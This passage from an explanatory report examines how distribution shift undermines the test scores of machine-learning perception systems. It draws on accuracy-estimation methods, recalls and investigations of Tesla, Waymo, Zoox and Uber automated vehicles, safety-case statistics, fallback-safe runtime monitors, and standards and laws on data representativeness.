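Cheng and colleagues assume that the change is a covariate shift and that the chosen neurons reflect the differences that matter. Their feasibility study used 20 neurons of a network for handwritten digits, a test set with too many sevens, eights and nines, and 5,300 images that stood in for runtime data. The solver usually took less than 15 minutes on a laptop. In most of the experiments, reshaping the test set brought its digit frequencies closer to those in the runtime data. This is encouraging, but they did not measure how close the recomputed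 accuracy was to the true accuracy.

This method may reveal a condition that is missing from the test data. If fog gives a neuron values that no test image produces, and more than a share ε of runtime images are foggy, no selection of test images can satisfy the requirement, so the solver finds no answer, which is a useful warning. But matching each neuron separately can miss new combinations of conditions. Suppose half of the test images show dry nights and half show rainy days, while half of the runtime images show rainy nights and half show dry days. A neuron for darkness and a neuron for rain would each have the same histogram in both datasets.

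Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, use only two conditions, familiar and shifted. They measure the network's accuracy in each on labelled data before release, then use an out-of-distribution detector to estimate the share s of shifted inputs during operation:

accuracy = (1 − s) · accuracy on familiar data + s · accuracy on shifted data.

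The detector makes mistakes, so the share of inputs it flags is not the same as s. If it flags a share v of shifted inputs and a share u of familiar ones, the total share it flags is m = v·s + u·(1 − s). Solving for s gives

s = (m − u)/(v − u).

For example, if a detector flags 90% of shifted inputs (v) and 5% of unshifted ones (u), and it flags 9.25% of all inputs, then the estimated share of shifted inputs is (0.0925 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 5%. One of the researchers' networks identified animals correctly in 91% of pictures from familiar wildlife cameras and 31% from new ones. With 5% of pictures from new cameras, its overall accuracy would be 88%. Without the correction for false alarms, the estimate would be 85.4%.

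A weak detector makes this calculation unstable, because v − u is small. The best of six detectors on a dataset of office and household objects averaged 61% accuracy over familiar and shifted images, which implies a v − u of 0.22. An error of one percentage point in the share of flagged images then becomes an error of 4.5 points in s. On another dataset, the best detector reached 90%, and the same error becomes 1.25 points.

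In simulations with five datasets, the estimated accuracy was typically within 1 to 10 points of the true value. The estimate was often ten times as accurate as the ordinary test score when shifted data was common, but the test score was usually at least as good when shifted data was rare. These averages include experiments in which the network processed images in batches and the researchers counted a whole batch as correct if its accuracy was not unusually low, which is less demanding than getting each image right. They also made each batch either entirely familiar or entirely shifted, and the estimates were much less accurate when they mixed the two within a batch.

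The method needs labelled examples of shifted data on which the network performs about as well as it will on the shifted data it later receives. In the researchers' medical example, a network outlined polyps, small growths in the bowel, adequately in 87% of familiar images, but in 74%, 71% and 33% of images from three other sources. If developers calibrated the estimate on the first of these sources and the system then received only images from the third, the estimated accuracy would be 41 percentage points too high, even with a perfect detector.

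Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also converted the accuracies into costs, using illustrative figures based on American medical prices. Having a clinician check every patient would cost about $1,925 per patient. The network alone became more expensive than that once about 40% of the images were shifted. When the detector passed suspicious images to a clinician, the combined system stayed cheaper than checking every patient until about 90% of the images were shifted. The cost estimates were fairly accurate for the combined system, but much too low for the network alone at high rates of shift.

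## What have recalls and investigations of automated vehicles shown?

Researchers can attribute a failure to distribution shift when they know what was in the training and test data, but public records about cars on the road rarely include this. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. Waymo and Zoox, which both run driverless taxis, left the form's space for the cause of the defect blank in four reports, which concerned school buses, flooded roads, construction zones and smoke. The companies explain some causes elsewhere in these reports but never describe their training or test data. Readers can therefore at most infer distribution shift in these cases, and sometimes the company's own account suggests a different cause.

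### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates under a human driver's supervision, using only cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it introduced a runtime monitor, software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether this monitor is defective. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes, and on 18 March 2026 moved it to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation covers an estimated 2.4 million cars.

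NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system's camera monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no warning until immediately before the crash. At 100 km/h a car travels 28 metres in a second, so a warning that late leaves almost no room to brake. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

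In those crashes the driving software and the monitor failed together, which separate tests of the two might not predict. Suppose the driving software misses a vehicle in one of 1,000 encounters, and the monitor misses one in 20 dangerous situations. If the failures were independent, both would happen in one of 20,000 encounters. But glare that hides a vehicle from the driving software may also affect a monitor that depends on the same cameras. In the worst case, the monitor fails every time the driving software does, and the driver gets no warning in one of 1,000 encounters.

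Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal November 2023 crash to the agency. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which suggests that it would have made no difference in the other six. Even in the three that might have been affected, an earlier warning might not have prevented the crash.

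The count of nine crashes may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Calculating a crash rate would also require knowing how far FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust.

The crashes may have happened because the conditions were rare or missing in the training data. A simpler explanation is that glare from the sun hid part of the image, leaving the network nothing to recognise there, whatever its training data contained. The driver's main protection is then the warning, which may fail if the monitor's own training and test data included too little glare and dust.

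NHTSA put this question to Tesla on 2 July 2026 in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). For two versions of the monitor, the agency asked for the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare and airborne dust, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. The breakdown by condition is important because dust, like the night scenes in the earlier detector's test set, may make up only a small part of the examples.

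In the letter, NHTSA also asks how long the software takes to detect poor visibility and alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot detect. It asks what Tesla had to give up to reduce needless braking, since a change that removes false alarms can also make a monitor miss more real problems. It also asks why Tesla changed one visibility alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Tesla had until 12 August to reply.

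NHTSA also listed public statements about FSD and asked whether they were accurate. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had written that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In another post, Tesla pointed out that its cars cover half a million miles every three and a half minutes and concluded that FSD can react safely to any strange situation, however rare. The mileage does not establish this. A large fleet will meet many rare situations, but someone still has to find them in the recordings and label them, and Tesla had trouble doing this even for crashes.

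### Hazards missed and hazards misjudged

Amazon's Zoox recalled the software on 105 cars in July 2026 after one of them, with nobody inside, drove into heavy smoke at the scene of a fire on 20 June. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox explains that its software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke in some situations. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) states that the car may enter an area of low visibility as a result. Zoox identified no injuries and no other event of this kind.

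Of all these cases, this one looks most like a condition that the test data barely covered. Zoox's developers had already considered smoke, though, since the company had measures to keep its cars away from fires and describes its correction as an improvement to an existing ability to detect heavy smoke. They may have had too few examples of smoke this thick, or the confidence threshold for reacting may have been too high. Zoox also mentions that there were no cones around the scene, but nothing in the recall report shows that the software had learned the shortcut of recognising emergency scenes mainly by their cones.

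A car can also recognise a hazard and respond wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled the software on 3,791 vehicles because they might do the same on other fast roads.

Waymo does not explain in the report why the car kept going. Perhaps the software detected the water but could not estimate its depth, or rated stopping on a fast road as more dangerous than continuing. Distribution shift could have contributed to either mistake if deep water was rare in the data. But a test that only measured how often the network detects water would have counted this encounter as a success.

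On the same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of floods on fast roads. In the earlier formula for the error rate, this lowers q_k, the share of runtime conditions that are flooded roads, but does not change the error rate on those roads. The restriction helps only as far as Waymo can predict where roads will flood. In May, the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

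In May, another Waymo car stopped at a junction when a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled it to. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car set off without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind the obstruction. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that Waymo found its software did not keep the officer's command in force while the officer was out of sight. Waymo found no other collision with this cause. Testing the network on single pictures of officers could not have revealed the fault, because it was in how the software retained the command over time.

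Lost tracking data also contributed to the best-known death involving an automated vehicle. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found in its 2019 report that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Tracking an object's movement normally protects a car against brief classification errors, but Uber's software discarded the record of her earlier movement each time the classification changed, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

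The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed. It also found that Uber had designed the software without allowing for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. These findings do not depend on whether a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road was rare in Uber's data, though that may well have been the case.

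### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo widened the range of conditions its cars met at runtime in November 2025, when it began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. The cars then regularly encountered closed ramps and lanes on fast roads. Waymo describes the events of the following spring in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The fullest account of the autumn's events is Tiền Phong's summary of a later recall filing, and that summary relies on the car website Carscoops.

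| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software, and begins to return to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars enter closed freeway lanes |
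| 6 November | Waymo changes its operating limits to keep cars out of closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter a construction zone marked with cones |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall |

Waymo states that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the ramp closure signs. It says that the cars in the Bay Area either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles and addressed both recognition and priorities. The new software also makes a car slow down if it might be in a construction zone.

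Twelve of the thirteen spring events happened on two days. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next is likely to mishandle it too. Errors can therefore cluster across vehicles, just as they cluster across consecutive frames in the earlier discussion. A road crew that sees one car in the wrong lane may soon see others behind it, and engineers may find only a few different mistakes among the thirteen events.

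CBS News reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) emphasised that the November events came after Waymo had taken corrective action, and called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". In The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, a DMV spokesman says three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, whereas Tiền Phong reports that three cars did so on 9 November. If the later date is right, or if these were separate events, three cars entered after Waymo had tightened its limits on 6 November.

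The June software may have reduced the failure rate even though new incursions followed. Suppose the fleet encountered 10,000 closures in the spring and entered 13 of them, then encountered 20,000 in the autumn and entered 11. The failure rate would have fallen from 0.13% to 0.055%, while the number of incidents hardly changed. Waymo expanded its freeway service during the year, to Miami in May and Austin in September. The autumn closures may also have looked different. They were marked by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, and software corrected for the spring's closures might not handle every such arrangement. Ruling out either explanation would require knowing the number and type of closures that the cars passed safely.

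The DMV also cited an event on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were conducting a traffic break. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains that patrol cars in a traffic break weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them. The first one he encountered confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind. He thinks the event shows that the software cannot interpret novel situations. This is a journalist's plausible interpretation, but it does not establish how often traffic breaks appeared in Waymo's data.

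California's restriction covers Waymo's driverless service and testing on freeways until the company demonstrates an effective fix. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in other states too. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for hand signals. The fix for hand signals was already complete, but Waymo was still working on the one for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Each recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

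### A fault that came with an update

Failures at runtime can also begin when the software changes and the roads stay the same. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why some of its cars stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. The cars had a feature that makes them move if they are blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Using these predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it and made the car move. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions.

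This is the clearest explanation of a cause in the four recall reports. The update changed the inputs to an existing feature, which resembles a distribution shift inside the system, although the explanation involves no change in the car's surroundings. Developers who had tested that feature by itself on the old predictions would not have seen the problem.

But the explanation may be incomplete. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after the date Waymo gave for the correction.

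### Waymo's crash record

None of this shows that Waymo's cars crash more often than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that, according to Waymo's data from 170 million driverless miles, its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes that involve pedestrians. That comparison comes from the company and depends on which drivers and roads are compared. The newspaper's *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* includes an independent analysis of federal data, which finds that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. A falling rate means that the cars crash less often per mile than they used to, but it doesn't show how they compare with human drivers.

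Even if both findings are right, the cars may be dangerous in a particular condition, because a crash rate, like a test score, is an average over conditions. Suppose a hypothetical fleet drives 100 million miles, 10,000 of them in closed freeway lanes, and averages 100 crashes per million miles in those lanes and one per million elsewhere. It would have about 100 crashes on ordinary roads and one in a closed lane, so the hundredfold higher rate in closed lanes would raise the total by only 1%. If human drivers average five crashes per million miles, the fleet would still be almost five times as safe overall. The fleet would also have a 37% chance of no crashes in closed lanes, in which case its record would contain no evidence of the danger.

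A crash record also omits failures that end without a crash. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven autumn entries into closed lanes, so all eleven count as safe driving in crash statistics. But the absence of collisions is weak evidence that such entries are harmless. If the outcomes were independent, eleven entries without a collision would rule out only collision probabilities above 24% per entry, at 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is larger, because some of the cars entered the same closure and their outcomes were probably related.

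Such a failure can also be too rare to appear in an ordinary test. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to CBS News, which is about 2.6 million between 1 October and 6 November. The eight entries in that period are a rate of roughly one in 330,000 trips. A test of 10,000 trips with the same mix of roads would have had about a 3% chance of including at least one. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 330,000, Waymo would need about a million trips without an entry, which would take the whole fleet two weeks. Tests that deliberately send cars past many kinds of closure would need far fewer trips, but they would cover only the kinds that the developers have thought of.

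## What follows for the safety case?

A company that wants to run delivery robots among pedestrians has to persuade a regulator, an insurer or its own safety board that the robots are safe enough. Engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use includes the operational design domain, meaning the places, weather, speeds and times of day in which the company intends the robots to work. The evidence usually includes the detector's test score, but the score supports only a small part of the argument.

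### From the test data to the street

Suppose the company claims that its robot will very rarely hit anyone. Its engineers point out that the robot stops for people it detects, and that the detector found 98% of the pedestrians in the test images. To support the claim, they must also show at least three things: that the test images represent the operational design domain, that the rest of the robot can cope with a detector that misses 2% of pedestrians, and that both will stay true as the street and the software change. A bigger test set from the same source would not show any of these. The engineers need evidence from outside the dataset, such as a year of weather records from the site or a count of how many people there use wheelchairs.

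In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), Willers, Sudholt and other engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch list nine "safety concerns" that can make this argument fail. Three are about how well the data match real conditions: the development data may approximate them badly, the world changes after data collection ends, and nobody knows how the network behaves in rare critical situations. Three others can make a test score misleading even when the runtime data come from the same source as the test data: overlap between test and training data, poor labels, and metrics that ignore which errors are dangerous. The rest are the network's brittleness, its unreliable confidence and the difficulty of understanding how it reaches an answer.

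Not every wrong answer causes harm. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that encounters a road sign requiring it to stop, of a kind its network has never seen. The network may misread the sign and the car may drive on, but if the network mistakes it for a different sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops and the error does no harm. Willers and colleagues point out that a car travelling at 30 km/h is in no danger of hitting a pedestrian 500 metres away, yet an ordinary metric counts a failure to detect that pedestrian the same as a failure to detect one directly in front of the car. A safety case therefore needs the rate of dangerous errors, which may be higher or lower than the test score suggests.

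Abrecht and colleagues expanded the list to fourteen concerns in four groups: the open world, the data, the network and the evaluation. Their list separates several problems that the 2020 list had largely combined under poor approximation of the real world. Developers may be unable to specify the operational design domain in enough detail, since they can list "rain" but not every pattern of pixels that rain produces. They may have specified a condition but collected too little data on it. Or they may have collected the data with a different camera from the one on the finished car. More driving may fix a shortage of data, but it won't fix a camera mismatch if the test vehicles still carry the old camera.

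Willers and colleagues propose that developers justify a dataset by first listing the factors that matter in the operational design domain, such as weather, road types, objects and small differences in how the factory mounts the sensors. The developers then check whether each variation occurs in the data and how often. Because a list can miss what matters in the pixels, they also examine the raw data, for instance with a network that compresses the images and shows which regions of the compressed space contain few examples. This could reveal gaps that the list missed, but not all of them, because the compressing network learns from the same images.

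Representative data and useful data can also conflict. Engineers usually measure risk as exposure times severity, so a rare but severe event may matter as much as a common, milder one. If fog makes up 0.1% of operation, a representative test set of 10,000 images contains about ten images of fog. Developers who add 1,000 more fog images learn much more about performance in fog, but the plain average over the enlarged set no longer estimates performance in use. Reweighting the results by condition, as for the night detector, corrects the estimate, but developers must then justify the assumed frequencies in the safety case as well.

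### Miles without a death

A company could try to avoid arguments about data by driving until the record proved its cars safe. Let p be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

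After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this kind of reasoning to driverless cars. Its benchmark is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 275 million miles without a death, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from the study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and ten deaths would raise it to about 1.6 billion.

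Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes longer still. Let h be the human rate, and suppose the cars' true rate is 0.8h, which is 20% lower. Over n miles they would cause about 0.8hn deaths. Using a normal approximation, the upper limit on their rate falls to the human rate when

0.8hn + 1.645 √(0.8hn) = hn.

This gives hn ≈ 54, or about 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites the same figure from RAND, which published Kalra and Paddock's report, and criticises such models because the normal distribution is inaccurate when crashes are few. The Poisson distribution suits rare events better and gives about 6.3 billion miles. Even after that distance, a fleet that really was 20% safer would have only about an even chance of passing.

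These figures are calculated as if nothing were known about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already have. Suppose that design reviews and simulations justify 90% confidence that a car's rate is 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, with a 10% chance that it is 5. After 50 million miles without a death, confidence in the lower rate rises to 98.8%. Starting from 50%, it would rise only to about 90%. Driving can therefore add useful evidence long before 275 million miles, but the conclusion then depends heavily on the earlier evidence, including any assumption that the test data were representative.

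All of this assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change. If a company covers 275 million miles with ten successive versions of its software, the current version may have driven only 27.5 million of them. That record alone is consistent with a rate of up to 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles. The company can count the earlier miles if it shows that the updates did not make the car more dangerous, but a small update can affect other parts of the system, as Waymo's school-bus fault showed.

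A change of conditions has a similar effect. Suppose that condition k made up a share p_k of the failure-free miles and will make up a share q_k of future miles. Even if the failure rate within each condition stays the same, the 95% limit for the new mix is

(3/n) × the largest value of q_k/p_k.

The record contains only 2.75 million miles in heavy rain, so if heavy rain rises from 1% of the miles to 20%, the limit becomes twenty times as high, about 22 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1.09. If a condition never occurred in the record, p_k is zero and no limit can be calculated from the record.

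The mailing list contributor accepts that the assumption of no change is normally wrong, but defends the calculation as a best case. If a company's mileage is too small to support its claim when nothing changes, it is also too small when something does. Kalra and Paddock concluded that regulators and developers would need new ways of showing safety and rules that can adapt.

### Error rates that are too high without any shift

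*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) argues that many networks would be too unreliable for critical systems even if runtime data matched the test data perfectly. Safety standards sort critical functions into integrity levels, which correspond roughly to tolerable failure rates. For functions that operate only occasionally, IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, allows about one failure in ten uses at the lowest level and one in 10,000 at the highest. For functions that operate continuously, the levels start at about one failure in 1,000 hours in aviation and about one in a million hours for cars.

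The best image classifiers of 2020 left the right class out of their top five answers for more than 1% of ImageNet photographs. That error rate is good enough only for the lowest level, and only for occasional use. A camera that takes ten images per second produces 36,000 an hour, so one failure in 1,000 hours means one in 36 million images. The lowest level for cars would require one in 36 billion. Cutting the error rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000 would leave a network far short of either rate. Even one in 36 million would be hard to demonstrate, because the 3/n rule requires testing 108 million independent images without an error.

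This comparison is too harsh for most robots. Integrity levels apply to functions such as braking, and a single misclassified frame seldom makes the brakes fail. Telling a thousand kinds of object apart is also harder than detecting that something is in the way. Lohn acknowledges that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts, and that some standards don't quantify software failure at all. Still, if each frame has a 1% chance of error, the robot's safety depends on whatever prevents those errors from causing harm, and the safety case needs evidence about that too.

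Lohn also questions whether networks break as soon as they leave their training conditions. He distorted 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, such as blurring and darkening, at ten strengths each, and tested five networks on them. Accuracy mostly fell gradually, but, as with the robot arms, a smooth average can hide sudden failures on single tasks. More usefully, he proposes that certifiers define levels of unfamiliarity, from "in-distribution" to "very far" out of distribution, estimate how often the system will encounter each level, and require a certain performance at each. A company would then have to state the frequencies and error rates that its argument needs. The frequencies of very unfamiliar conditions would be hard to defend, since nobody has observed those conditions often.

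### Narrower domains and more sensors

Restricting the operational design domain is often the cheapest response. A robot that works only in dry weather doesn't need a detector that works in rain, as long as the operator can keep it out of the rain. Suppose 20% of hours are wet and the forecast predicts 95% of them. If the robot stays indoors for those, rain falls during about 1.2% of its remaining working hours, so it still needs a way to notice rain and get home. A restriction works less well for conditions that the operator can't forecast, such as smoke or a police officer directing traffic, and it does nothing for conditions that nobody thought to exclude.

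Redundant sensors can make a system reliable even when each sensor is not. The car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, uses levels from A to D, with D the strictest, and Lohn notes that two sufficiently independent components at level B can together meet level D. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses come from thick fog, which blinds both. The joint rate is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

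By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 encounters without a miss would show that one sensor misses fewer than one obstacle in 1,000. Showing directly that the pair misses fewer than one in a million would take about 3 million such encounters. An engineer who tests the sensors separately and multiplies their miss rates avoids most of that testing by assuming that the sensors fail independently. This assumption may fail under distribution shift.

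### Planning so that a safe fallback always exists

A monitor that detects trouble is useful only if the machine can then do something safe. Lohn observes that a car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger, and must steer somewhere even if its camera images are unlike anything in the training data. Stopping can also be dangerous, since a delivery drone that lands as soon as its vision fails may come down on a busy road.

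*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a controller that keeps a safe fallback available before the monitor raises an alarm. It uses model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first, and then plans again from the new position.

The engineers first choose the largest error in the network's estimates that the controller must tolerate. In their example, an aircraft taxied along a runway while a network used camera images to estimate its distance from the centre line and the direction it was pointing. The controller had to tolerate errors of up to 1.3 metres and 7 degrees, and any larger error counted as a fault.

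They also define a recovery set, a group of states in which the machine can stay safe without the network. For the aircraft, this means standing still on the runway, and for the drone, having landed somewhere other than the road. To reach these states, the machine may use only measurements it can trust when vision fails, such as the aircraft's speed from its wheel sensors.

At every step, the controller computes two plans. The normal plan pursues the task, and the fallback plan leads to the recovery set within a fixed number of steps using only the trusted measurements. The fallback plan must work for every disturbance and estimation error within the stated limits. Both plans must begin with the same action, so if the monitor raises an alarm after that action, the rest of the fallback plan is still valid and the machine follows it. If there is no alarm, the controller computes a new pair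 of plans. When no normal action would leave a fallback available, the controller has to choose a slower or more cautious action.

The remaining task is to set the monitor's threshold. Sinha and colleagues record runs in which they know the true position, and note the monitor's anomaly score at the first fault in each run. Suppose that they have 99 such scores and accept a 5% risk of missing a fault. The monitor raises an alarm whenever a new score is higher than at least five of the 99. If conditions have not changed, the score at a new fault is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking, so it falls among the lowest five with a probability of 5%. With m recorded faults and a chosen risk δ, their general guarantee is

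P(missed fault) ≤ δ + 1/(m + 1) + TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between calibration and operation in the probability of any event involving these faults. The method works even with a poor anomaly score, though it will then raise more false alarms.

They tested the planner on a simulated drone with a perfect monitor. When the vision failed during a landing, the planner flew the drone away into open space, while with a controller that planned only for the normal case, the drone crashed. In another task, the drone had to cross a road. The planner slowed it down on the near side until it found a plan that would let the drone reach a landing place on the far side. With a controller that looked for a fallback only after the failure, the drone came down on the road.

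The aircraft test used a real anomaly score, from a network that reconstructs each image and does so poorly when the image is unfamiliar. The vision network was trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings in the X-Plane flight simulator. The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 runs with varied weather and times of day, then tested the system on 900 more. The share of missed faults stayed within the guarantee at every risk level they tried, and false alarms were close to zero for risk levels as low as 5%. At a risk level of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs in which the monitor stopped the aircraft, it would otherwise have left the runway.

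This is good evidence that developers can make a system safer in a new context without retraining the network. But the evidence comes only from simulation, and the calibration runs came from the same mix of weather as the test runs. The guarantee weakens if the weather at runtime differs from that mix. In the example with 99 faults, if a new kind of weather adds 0.3 to the total variation distance, the guaranteed limit rises from 6% to 36%.

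The number of recorded faults also limits how low the risk bound can be. A 5% risk requires at least 20 recorded faults, and a risk of one in a million would require about a million. The bound applies only to runs in which a fault occurs, so the risk across all runs can be lower. If one run in 100 has a fault and the monitor misses 5% of faults, one run in 2,000 goes unprotected. Sinha and colleagues' controller also can't return to normal operation after an alarm, and it needs a recovery set that the machine can reach. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but a car in the middle lane of a freeway has fewer safe options.

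### Starting small and retesting

Companies can limit the harm from errors in a safety case by releasing a system in stages. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes this approach for driverless vehicles that need an exemption from federal vehicle standards. The first authorisation may allow a small, slow service in one area. The agency can then widen what it permits as the technology improves, or change the terms if safety problems appear. In July 2026, it allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years under such an arrangement (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*).

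How much an early stage can prove about the next one depends on how fast the service grows. If the first stage has n trips without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3/n. At that rate, the company could have as many as 30 failures in the next stage if it makes ten times as many trips, or six if it makes twice as many, even though its earlier record was accurate. These figures assume that the mix of conditions stays the same. If the company also moves from quiet streets to freeways, the shares p_k and q_k change too, and the early record may be of little use for predicting failures in the next stage.

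Field data also lets developers repeat the test. If they label 2,000 randomly chosen images from the current month, Hoeffding's inequality gives them the current error rate to within three percentage points, without assuming that the old test set represents current street conditions. This would reveal the rise in the night detector's error rate from 2.9% to 12.8%, but not a failure that happens once in a million images. To find rare failures, developers have to search the recordings. They usually add the failures they find to the training data. Those images can then no longer serve as independent test data, so developers need further examples of the same condition to check whether the correction works beyond the cases they fixed.

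### What standards and laws require

Most current texts call for representative data and monitoring after release, but they differ in whom they bind. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers harm from systems that work as designed but are not good enough for their task. According to Abrecht and colleagues, its clause 11 requires companies to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires them to monitor vehicles in the field after release, to check their estimate of that risk and to find new risks as the surroundings change.

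ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this thinking to machine learning in road vehicles. It covers requirements for datasets, the safety argument and measures during operation. Abrecht and colleagues describe their group's safety concerns as one of its inspirations. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard but must later review. A pavement robot is outside the formal scope of both documents, but its makers could follow the same reasoning.

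UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, is built around the safety case. It focuses on self-driving vehicles but is also meant for other autonomous products, so it is the closest fit for a delivery robot. Developers who follow it are expected to justify the claim that their data cover the operational design domain, and to track indicators after release that would show if an assumption in the safety case was wrong. Like the ISO documents, it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

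In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its non-binding guidance on machine learning in aviation. It covers systems that assist people or work with them. Under the guidance, applicants define an operational design domain for the learned component as well as for the aircraft, and show that the data are complete and representative for the component's domain. They also plan which data to record in service for continuing safety assessment.

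The EU AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for systems it classes as high-risk to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", taking into account the setting in which the system will operate. Providers must also monitor these systems after sale. These duties don't apply directly to road vehicles or aircraft, but EU lawmakers must take them into account when they write the rules for those products. Whether a particular robot falls under the high-risk duties depends on its use and on the product law that covers it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

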